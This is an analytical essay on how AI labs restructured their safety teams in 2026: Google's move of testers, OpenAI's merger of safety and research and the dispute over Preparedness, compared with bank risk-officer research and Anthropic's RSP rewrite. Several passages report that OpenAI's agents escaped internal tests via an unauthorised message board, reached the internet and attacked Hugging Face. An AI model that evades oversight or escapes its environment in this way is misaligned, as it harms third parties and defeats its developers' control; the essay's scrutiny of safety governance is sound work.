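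The destination was also less novel than it sounds, because policy and safety staff at Google have shared managers before. Until early 2024, Google's global affairs division housed a small group called Responsible Innovation, which reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that when Google restructured the group, a spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form but wouldn't give details. Stanford's *Tom Lue* shows that one DeepMind executive has overseen legal affairs, public policy and the frontier safety and governance teams together. Still, testing an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge requires more access to it than checking a project against written principles does.

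The best innocent explanation is that circumstances had changed since 2024. One version is that DeepMind was becoming a more ordinary part of Google, so its corporate functions were moving to headquarters and the responsibility team went with them. Employees described this closer integration to Nolan, although Google disputed that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Closer integration would explain the timing, but it is a different reason from the one Google gave.

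A second version is that the models now reach so many people through so many products that safety staff need to work with the whole company. Pichai and Hassabis say the Gemini app alone has more than 950 million monthly users. The argument is decent for moving the people who study chatbots' psychological effects, since those effects depend on how people use a product. It is much weaker for weapons testing, which mostly concerns what a model can do before it goes into any product.

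Both explanations are plausible, but an outsider has had to supply them. A court reviewing an agency wouldn't supply reasons on the agency's behalf. Under Chenery it judges the reasons the agency gave, and under Fox it expects the agency to acknowledge a change in policy and explain it. Google has no such duty. It could still have answered its staff's main objection in a sentence, by promising the team the same access to Gemini's developers and unreleased models as before, but its statement to the Journal doesn't include that promise.

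On the Mt. Healthy question, Google probably wouldn't have moved the team that month without commercial pressure, since Cai's sources connect the whole August restructuring to catching up with rivals. But none of them said that Google wanted weaker tests, and other teams were also leaving DeepMind, so this one might have left regardless of what its testers were finding. Google's explanation looks incomplete rather than false, which is slight evidence of a cut, mostly because the question about access remains unanswered.

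### OpenAI's account of ending Mission Alignment

OpenAI's explanation for ending its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 offers less detail to test against the five questions. The company called the change a "routine reorganisation", according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026). A spokesperson said that the staff had moved to different roles doing similar work but did not name the roles, according to *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* (Data Phoenix).

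"Routine" describes how often something happens, not why, so no fact about the team could show it to be wrong. If the road safety regulator had told the Supreme Court that it dropped the airbag rule in a routine review, it would have lost without any argument about seatbelts. OpenAI's claim that similar work continues can at least be checked in principle. But it leaves open why the work didn't continue in one team, since someone presumably had a reason for that if the work was worth continuing.

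Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's description of the team became narrower. When Sam Altman created the role of head of mission alignment in September 2024, Weights & Biases' *More leadership changes at OpenAI* described Joshua Achiam's job as ensuring that the company's culture and operations matched its mission. By the time the team closed, OpenAI was calling it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission. A company that wanted a closure to look minor might describe the team that way. But the broader description is a journalist's paraphrase, and an event page from OpenAI (2026) credits Achiam with "defining and evangelizing the mission", which falls between the two. Panda says that the team existed to keep the company's models safe, which OpenAI's own descriptions don't support.

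If the team mainly explained the mission to people, ending it removed little from the safety process. If it also checked whether OpenAI was living up to the mission, somebody else should be doing that now, and an outsider should look for who it is. It can't be Achiam, who was due to leave in July with no successor named, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

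OpenAI could say that it treated Mission Alignment like similar teams, since it had already ended Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but critics would cite the same closures against it. A better comparison would be with OpenAI's other teams of about seven people, such as those in sales or design. If those teams last about 17 months on average, "routine" is accurate.

OpenAI gave a more useful answer in August, when it denied disbanding Preparedness. It told The Next Web that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. That doesn't show the new arrangement works as well as the old one, but a journalist or regulator could ask Jain which of the Preparedness team's tests those leaders now run. OpenAI hasn't said whom to ask about Mission Alignment.

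## Reporting lines and the power to stop a release

In 2026, Google moved safety staff further from the people who build its models. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's merger had brought safety staff closer to the people who build its own. Critics objected to both changes and could be right about both, but an outsider can't tell from the direction of a move alone whether a company is cutting safety.

People argue about reporting lines because a team's boss usually sets its priorities, approves its hiring and judges its leader's performance. An embedded safety team works within the group building the models and reports to that group's leader, while an independent safety team reports to someone outside the group whose work it checks.

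### The case for sitting with the researchers

Testers who work beside the engineers can try out a model while it is still training. If they hear that its coding has suddenly improved, they can test it for hacking that week. They also learn how the engineers train the models, which helps them guess what problems to look for. For instance, a tester who knows that the engineers have been training models to work in groups will think to check whether the models also work together without permission.

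Early access also makes problems easier to fix. An engineer who learns of a fault during training may be able to correct it in the next stage. If testers first see the finished model two weeks before launch, fixing the same fault could take months, and the company has already announced a date. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Zeff, the Wired reporter who broke the news of the July merger, that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them.

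The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped during internal tests, and the one mainly responsible was a research model the company had never meant to release. A safety team that only checked products before launch would have had no reason to look at it.

### The case for reporting to someone else

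A tester embedded in the team building a model reports to a boss who also wants the model finished. This can affect testing even if the boss never orders anyone to ignore a fault. A tester who holds up a launch in March may need the same boss's approval for two new staff in April, and after a few such experiences may raise only the objections that seem likely to succeed. To outsiders, the drop in objections would look as if the company's models had become safer.

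An independent safety team has less to fear from objecting to a release. If it has its own budget, the head of research can't punish it by giving its computing time to another team. If its leader's bonus doesn't depend on the launch date, delaying the launch won't reduce it. The Next Web reports that critics of OpenAI's merger say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

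Separate reporting lines also make disagreements easier to see. When the head of safety and the head of research report to different people, they have to take a serious dispute to someone above them both, who will probably want it in writing. A single person running both groups can settle the dispute quickly and privately.

The price of independence is often ignorance. Google's staff feared exactly this when they told managers that they would see less of the Gemini developers' work. A team with complete freedom to object is of little use if it doesn't know what to object to. One way to compare the two arrangements is to split a team's usefulness into two parts:

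*chance of stopping a dangerous fault = chance of finding it × chance that the company acts on the finding*

Suppose an independent team finds half of all dangerous faults and the company acts on 80% of those, so 40% of all dangerous faults are stopped. The company then moves the team into research, where it finds 80% of the faults but the company acts on only 60% of those. The share of faults stopped rises to 48%. If the company acted on only 40% of those the team found, the share would fall to 32%. These figures are invented, but they show how the same move, with the same honest explanation, could make safety better or worse.

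A manager is more willing to act on a fault that takes a day to fix than on one that takes a month. Embedded testers should therefore be most effective with faults that appear early and least effective with those that appear just before a launch, when their manager has the most to lose by acting on them.

A company cuts safety by removing people, tests or powers, and it can do that under either form, so neither form is a cut in itself. A company can also combine the advantages of both. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for settling disputes.

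### What happened to banks with stronger risk officers

Banks have a similar problem with the chief risk officer, the executive who is supposed to notice when loans and trades could ruin the bank. In a boom, a good risk officer has to tell colleagues to give up profits that rivals are making. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested hundreds of banks at once, so economists could check whether the officer's position matters.

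Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest publicly traded US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They used annual reports and other filings to build an index of the strength of each company's risk management. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. The index also included whether the directors on the board's risk committee had banking experience and how often they met.

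Companies with a high score in 2006 owned fewer of the mortgage securities that lacked government backing, traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets and had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis. Their shares did only slightly better. Ellul and Yerramilli then followed the companies from 2000 to 2008, using an equation of roughly this form:

*risk this year = company effect + year effect + β × last year's index + other factors*

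The number β shows how risk changes with the index after allowing for the other factors in the equation, such as size, profitability and the chief executive's pay. It was negative for three measures of risk, including tail risk, which is the average loss on a company's shares over the stock market's worst 5% of days that year. When a company's index rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its tail risk was 0.62 standard deviations lower and the overall volatility of its shares was 0.6 standard deviations lower. The version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* that the Journal of Finance published in 2013 covers 1995 to 2010 and again links a higher index to lower tail risk, and also to a higher return on assets.

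These are large differences, but the index mostly measures rank, pay and the board's attention. A safety team inside a research group could have all three. The evidence on reporting lines themselves comes from *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). The study uses data on how 372 US banks were run in 2006, and on their share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' money) from July 2007 to the end of 2008.

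Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other risk management arrangements they examined made no clear difference. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and on some measures did worse. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a risk officer on the executive board, so the comparison between reporting lines probably covers far fewer banks than the full sample.

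The main difficulty with both studies is that careful banks may choose strong risk officers. A board that was nervous about mortgages in 2006 might have hired a forceful risk officer to report to it and also told its traders to avoid mortgages. That bank would have come through the crisis well even if nobody had listened to the officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli call this possibility risk culture, and they tried to rule it out. Their equation includes a company effect, which removes any lasting difference in caution between companies by comparing each company with itself in other years. It doesn't account for a company that became more cautious partway through and changed its risk officer and its trading together. So they also used each company's history from at least three years earlier to isolate the effect of the index, and the result held. This helps as long as that history has no separate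 influence on present risk. They also point out that selection can work the other way, because a company with dangerous businesses has more need of a strong risk officer. That would make risk officers look less useful than they are. Aebi and colleagues compared different banks in a single crisis, so their result is more vulnerable to differences in risk culture.

A cleaner approach is to study banks that the law forced to appoint a risk officer, because a forced appointment isn't evidence that the bank is careful. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law passed after the financial crisis. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. But a bank forced to appoint an officer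 may choose someone with no influence, so this kind of study measures the effect of having an officer at all, which could be much smaller than the effect of having a strong one.

For AI companies, the banking evidence gives some reason to worry when a safety leader loses rank, pay or a direct line to the board. It is less informative about moving a safety team into research. Neither study tested the closest banking equivalent, a risk officer who reports to the head of trading. That arrangement would probably work badly, but this is a guess. Both studies also measured losses to shareholders, who have a reason to want those losses prevented. If an AI model helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company.

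### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

In July 2026 Chen told OpenAI's staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, which is the work of making models behave as their developers intend, and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. A safety researcher's objection to a launch could therefore pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before reaching the chief executive.

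Chen stressed coordination in the memo that Zeff saw and early influence on decisions in his statement to Wired. These reasons are compatible, and he gave both when the change became public, which counts in the merger's favour on the courts' question about timing.

Events soon supported the point about coordination. OpenAI later disclosed that in late May one of its internal teams had seen an agent (a model carrying out a task by itself) use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board. They wiped it by chance while rebuilding a server, then let the tests resume, and within days the agents had built another.

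Wired reported the merger on 10 July, ten days before OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face, so Chen can't have used the attack as an excuse for the merger. The failure also happened mostly under the old structure, which critics sometimes treat as the safe one. At that time Preparedness had its own head and Heidecke ran safety systems.

But a need for coordination is a reason for safety and research to work more closely together, not for both to answer to the chief research officer. OpenAI could have kept separate reporting lines and written a rule about who must be told of a warning and how soon. It promised such rules after the attack.

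Glaese's background makes the merger look better, because someone who has run alignment is more likely to understand a safety objection than a manager who has only shipped products. But she is now responsible for both research and safety when they conflict, and Chen promised safety staff a role in launch decisions, which is less than a veto. If the next head of research and safety comes from the product side, the same structure could work quite differently.

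It would help to know whom Heidecke reported to before the merger. If he already reported to Chen, the merger mainly added a layer between them. If he reported to the chief executive, the merger was a much bigger demotion. The Next Web says this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader, which suggests the change was smaller than some coverage implied.

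The process of merging the teams may also have caused trouble. Axios cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the escapes came to light. People who are changing jobs forget to hand things over, which can weaken testing for a few months even when the final arrangement is an improvement.

The merger alone is weak evidence of a cut. A company that wanted its testers to raise fewer objections might do this, but so might one whose testers kept finding out about models too late. The banking results raise the likelihood ratio slightly above 1, because the safety leader is now at least three steps from the board.

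### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

The merger left at least one specialist post in place. Engadget noted in July that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, whose job was to get ready for severe risks from its models. OpenAI had hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February.

A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Scandinaro's team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied it. According to The Verge's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, the Financial Times said that OpenAI had divided the team's responsibilities by subject and moved them into existing teams.

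Two outlets that had repeated the original story corrected it on 18 August. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood Scandinaro's departure as head to be "the only change to the team". The Next Web kept its article up and added a note above it with OpenAI's denial. It admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and treated the division of duties among existing teams as undisputed.

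The two corrections can't both be entirely right. If Scandinaro's exit was the only change, the specialists in biology and cybersecurity stayed where they were, and OpenAI did not move their subjects into other teams. OpenAI's public statement fits either version, because the specialists could all report to Jain whether or not they still form a team.

Nobody disputes the role of senior staff in each subject, or that Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness. The Next Web says he now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is over whether the specialists still belong to one team and whether anyone moved their work.

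Knowing what the team did helps in judging whether it still exists. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* places Preparedness within Safety Systems and lists its work as measurement, mitigation and coordination. A company can divide measurement and much of mitigation by subject without losing much, and biologists may well design better tests for biological risk if they work with other biologists. Coordination is harder to divide because it consists of making the separate pieces fit together. If the specialists still plan together and produce a joint assessment, OpenAI has a good case that the team exists. If each of them reports separately to Jain, the Financial Times was closer to the truth, even if every test continues.

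OpenAI also reportedly described the change as "streamlining", which is consistent with removing a layer of management. If that is what happened, both the denial and much of the original report would be roughly accurate.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, The Verge's article and an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents all go back to the Financial Times, so readers who count them as separate confirmations could easily get this dispute wrong. The OECD entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), records the disbanding as a fact, but it dates from two days before the corrections, and an AI system wrote its summary from press coverage.

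OpenAI's next actions are some evidence against the idea that nobody was left to object. On 18 August, the day of the corrections, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how new safeguards were setting the pace of its work on new models. OpenAI said that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August and that it had moved staff into security, safety and alignment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave its Astra model the company's highest rating for cyber risk, which none of its models had received before. The company was still applying its safety framework a month after the reported disbanding, even though the delays were expensive.

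A company that had just cut safety to save money would be less likely to do all this. But OpenAI's models had recently attacked another business, and regulators were watching. Almost any company would slow down in those circumstances, even one that would otherwise have ignored its testers. OpenAI also hasn't said who made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from the specialists under Jain or from executives worried about another scandal.

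### What an organisation chart leaves out

Even a complete and accurate organisation chart of OpenAI would leave much of this unresolved, because a team's influence depends on powers the chart doesn't show. A team can lose any of these powers while keeping the same name, leader and boss.

| Power | What to ask the company | How a team could lose it without moving |
|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | Who can delay a release or halt a training run, and who can restart it? | Executives start to treat its objections as advice |
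| Appeal | If its boss overrules the team, whom can it go to? | The committee that hears appeals stops meeting |
| Budget | Who decides how many staff and how much computing power it gets? | Researchers borrow its computing time before each launch |
| Access | Which models can it test, and how early? | It receives each new model a little later than the last |
| Overall view | Who reads all the results together before a decision? | Each specialist reports on one subject only |

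Stop authority, the power to delay or block a release, matters most when the team and its boss disagree. The Hugging Face attack showed that it has to cover training and internal tests too. OpenAI's new rules do this for the most severe alerts. The company expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. This may protect the public better than a change of boss would, since a junior engineer can follow the rule at three in the morning without asking Glaese or Chen. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards). Such a rule would require the people who want to continue to make their case first, instead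 of requiring a tester to prove that something is wrong.

Appeals can also go through bodies that don't appear in a chart of teams. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and in 2024 the company said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Zico Kolter, a computer science professor on the board, became the committee's chair that year and that Sam Altman left the committee. If Jain can take a concern straight to Kolter, the three steps between her and the board matter much less. But if the committee hears only what Chen passes on, its formal power to delay a release won't help when she and Chen disagree.

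A second body, the Safety Advisory Group, is made up of staff. OpenAI told Obsolete in 2025 that it had brought all its safety governance under this group, with Sandhini Agarwal as chair. Axios reports that Agarwal left the company in July 2026, the same month as the merger and the reported end of Preparedness. Her departure drew much less attention than those changes, but if she was still chair, the choice of her successor may affect more launches than either one.

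A safety team's budget includes computing power as well as salaries, and researchers at an AI company always want more computing power. When testers and researchers share a boss, they compete for the same machines, and the boss can give the researchers priority without announcing a cut to testing. OpenAI said in August that it was using far more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. That is evidence of effort, but it would be more reassuring to know that Jain controls a fixed share that Glaese and Chen can't take back before a launch.

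Access is easier for outsiders to ask about, because a company can give dates. It could say how many days its testers had with a model before release and whether they also saw versions from earlier in training. An embedded team should have good access on both counts. If OpenAI's testers now get models later than they did before July, Chen's main argument for the merger fails.

The Next Web complained that after the Preparedness change "no single team now holds the whole picture". The lack of such a view hurt banks during the financial crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli quote Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, on senior managers who knew about the risky mortgages on their own books but didn't realise that they were exposed to the same mortgages through other companies and securities. AI risks can add up in a similar way. A cyber specialist might judge a model's hacking skills manageable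 as long as it stays in its test environment, while a colleague who studies self-improvement finds that the model is getting better at escaping it. Each finding might seem tolerable alone, but together they could mean that the model can use its hacking skills outside the test environment. According to OpenAI, the person who now considers such findings together is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems.

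## Records of what the safety process did before and after

Some of what a safety process does becomes public, even though outsiders can seldom find out who at OpenAI or Google has the power to stop a release. They can see whether a company publishes a safety report with a new model, and testers sometimes tell journalists how many days they had to test it. Outsiders can compare such facts from before and after a reorganisation to start judging whether safety got better or worse, without knowing why the company made the change.

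### Making a fair comparison

The baseline should start well before the announcement, because a company can understaff and underfund a team for a year before closing it. Comparing the month before the closure with the month after would then show little difference.

The comparison also needs several releases from both before and after the reorganisation. Suppose a company releases three models before it and three after, and the three with the shortest testing all come after. If the reorganisation made no difference and the order came down to luck, the chance of this would be 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three of the six models and only one of them picks the three with the shortest testing. With one model before and one after, the chance that the later model had the shorter testing would be 1 in 2, so a single rushed release is very weak evidence.

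That calculation assumes the outsider had already decided to look at days of testing. Someone who checks ten unrelated measures and reports the worst has about a 40% chance of finding a 1-in-20 pattern by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Writing down a short list of measures beforehand avoids this.

Even a real change may have another cause, such as new tools that make testing quicker at every company. One way to allow for this is to look at a similar company that didn't reorganise:

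*effect of the reorganisation ≈ change at the company − change at the similar company*

If typical testing time falls from 40 days to 20 at the company that reorganised, and from 40 to 28 at one that didn't, the reorganisation may explain 8 of the 20 lost days. The other 12 probably have a cause that both companies share. Those 12 days still matter to anyone who uses the models, but they aren't evidence about the reorganisation. This comparison works less well in AI than in industries with hundreds of firms, because the few leading AI companies react to each other. The second company may have shortened its testing because the first did.

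| Measure | Where outsiders may find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing | Testers who talk to journalists | More testers or better tools can do the same work in less time |
| Outside testers' access | The testers' own reports | A company can invite more testers and show them less |
| Safety report published with the release | The company's website on launch day | The report may be thin, or the company may decide that the model doesn't need one |
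| Tests dropped or added | Successive safety frameworks and reports | A company may run tests it doesn't publish, or stop running tests it still lists |
| Computing power promised and delivered | Public pledges and leaks | The pledge may not define what the percentage is a percentage of |
| Releases delayed | Company statements | Nobody outside may know the original date |

Outside testers' reports may become more useful as a baseline, because the protocols for the four organisations now assessing OpenAI from inside include terms for publishing their findings.

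### More testers but less testing

The table omits the number of safety staff because that number can rise while each model gets less testing. Suppose a company has 60 testers and releases 4 models a year, and after a reorganisation it has 80 testers and releases 12. It has gone from 15 testers per model to about 7.

*person-years of testing per release = testers ÷ releases per year*

Human testing per model falls from 15 person-years to 6.7, a drop of 56%, although safety staff grew by a third. The company can truthfully announce that it has more safety staff than ever while doing much less human testing on each model.

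Whether the models are less safe depends partly on what the company released. If 8 of the 12 releases were small updates that needed one person-year of testing each, the testers had 72 person-years left for the 4 major models. That is 18 per major model, which is more than before.

Automated testing could also make up the difference. Suppose 10 of the original 15 person-years went to routine tests and 5 to work that needs experts, such as inventing new ways to attack the model. The company automates the routine tests and assigns 20 of its 80 testers to maintain them. The other 60 can give each of the 12 releases 5 person-years of expert work, as before.

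A company that says it has replaced human testing with automated tests should be able to show that the automated tests find what people used to find. It could use both methods on the same models for a few months and count the faults that only people caught. It could also plant known faults and see how many the automated tests detect. It would need to repeat these checks as models changed, because automated tests are designed to find the kinds of fault their designers had in mind.

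Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a similar case. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons filters between April and September. In October it declared the goal met. Anthropic was right to set the goal first and to compare the system with human attackers. But it judged the result itself, and a system that is good at getting past a filter may be useless at detecting that a model is deceiving its testers.

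### The computing power promised to Superalignment

When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all of them said the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI gave the team far less in its quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

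The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. It also covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI had promised the team 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI's annual supply had since grown to 400 units, 5 would be about 1% of it. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%. Depending on which total that share is measured against, it could be a flagrant breach or close to the least generous reading of the promise.

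Altman later said that the 20% was for safety work across the whole company, and OpenAI said it was keeping its commitment. On that reading, OpenAI could count work unrelated to Superalignment toward the 20%, although it had announced the pledge and the team together.

The refused requests seem better evidence than the percentages, because they mean that the team had work it wanted to do and that executives preferred to use the chips for something else. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted to fire Altman, who soon returned, but one said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the majority is right, the shortage may have had as much to do with Sutskever's loss of influence as with any view about safety.

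Either way, the shortage came before OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, so a baseline from that spring would make the closure look like a small loss. A comparison with the promise made the previous summer shows that the closure ended a much longer decline.

### Shorter testing and a missing report

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Its sources, eight people familiar with the matter, described a less thorough process with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week by 2025. Both articles, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), repeat the Financial Times report.

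Eight sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and one busy month can't explain a fall in testing time from six months to a week. But the baseline is a single model, GPT-4, which may have been tested for unusually long. Testing times for the models in between would show whether the time fell steadily or dropped after a particular decision.

OpenAI told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that talk of reduced testing wasn't very fair. It also pointed to the new version of its safety framework, published four days after the report. OpenAI argued in the framework that it could now improve models with less training, so it released them more often and needed tests that could keep up. It planned to run automated tests on every model the framework covered and occasionally check them with slower "deep dives" by experts.

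This argument about automation, from the invented example, could well be right for many tests, but it can't be right for all of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists laboratory studies of biological risk among the possible deep dives, and those take more than a week. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides when to ask for a deep dive. To judge whether testing got weaker, an outsider would want to know how many deep dives OpenAI did in the year before the change and the year after it, and how often they contradicted the automated results.

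Anthropic has had trouble with both fast and slow tests. In 2024 it found that testing every three months made its teams rush. It later supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk, but more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. So a company can have a good reason to move away from slow tests, though this doesn't make fast tests any better.

On 14 April 2025, three days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and didn't need one. The next day, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. The two statements are consistent, but they leave OpenAI to decide which models count as frontier models. Obsolete points out that OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks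 before publishing a safety report that called the tool a frontier model.

OpenAI had reorganised shortly before this. The head of Preparedness had recently moved to a healthcare team, and the Safety Advisory Group had been running safety governance under its new chair for about two months. When OpenAI's report was missing, Google hadn't yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro either, which suggests that competition was affecting both companies. The two cases are evidence that reporting had become less reliable, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's reorganisation was the cause.

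### What OpenAI changed in its framework

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, under its original 2023 framework, OpenAI would not release a model above "medium" risk. The 2025 version allows it to release a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The old ratings also took safeguards into account, so the new rule may not be as much weaker as it sounds. OpenAI used to put the safeguards on a model and test it again to see what it could still do. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. This may well be better science, since a model that refuses a tester's request might still give in to a more determined attacker. But it also replaces a score with a judgement, which is harder for an outsider to check.

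OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, under the framework and said it would handle this through its usage rules instead. Its reason was that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old framework's top level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, and such a model could presumably do severe harm.

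OpenAI also prioritised continuously attacking its own safeguards over running safety drills. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was happy to see an update overall but said OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained to be especially good at dangerous tasks. The list of changes at the back of the framework mentions the drills but not this promise.

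The new version requires more of OpenAI in other ways. It tracks self-improving AI as a separate risk and requires reports on whether safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, praises the new version for covering the danger of a misaligned model inside the company, which the old one barely mentioned. But the review concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it rarely specifies how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

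OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has to confirm the release, announce the adjustment, satisfy itself that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can check only the announcement. Executives can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or decide without it, so a release over the group's objections wouldn't necessarily break the framework.

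OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds in September 2026. In May it had published a separate document on its legal duties, but said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that another revision was on the way.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy

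Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed language implying that it would pause if it lacked the required safeguards. The policy, first published in 2023, had tied those safeguards to what its models could do. If a model became able to help with biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stronger protections in place before going further.

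Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company alone might be unable to provide the protections the policy would eventually require. It quoted the research institute RAND as saying that the highest standard of security against hackers is "currently not possible".

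Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if a careful company pauses alone, the world may become less safe, because the least careful companies then set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore relaxed the rule because of a forecast, and that forecast suits a company that wants to keep releasing models. The forecast could still be right, but an outsider can't check it against anything that has already happened.

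The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved protection against foreign governments stealing Anthropic's models to the recommendations. In exchange, Anthropic promised a published list of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promised to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe.

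In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions of the policy. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have committed to a minimum level of safety staff or spending.

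Yet Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. Anthropic had not lowered any protection it already had. The old policy also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so the promise to pause had never been as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that he expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast".

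Anthropic has done at least part of what it promised in the exchange. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. METR, an outside evaluator, has since reviewed part of the report. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its website on 2 December.

### Models held back

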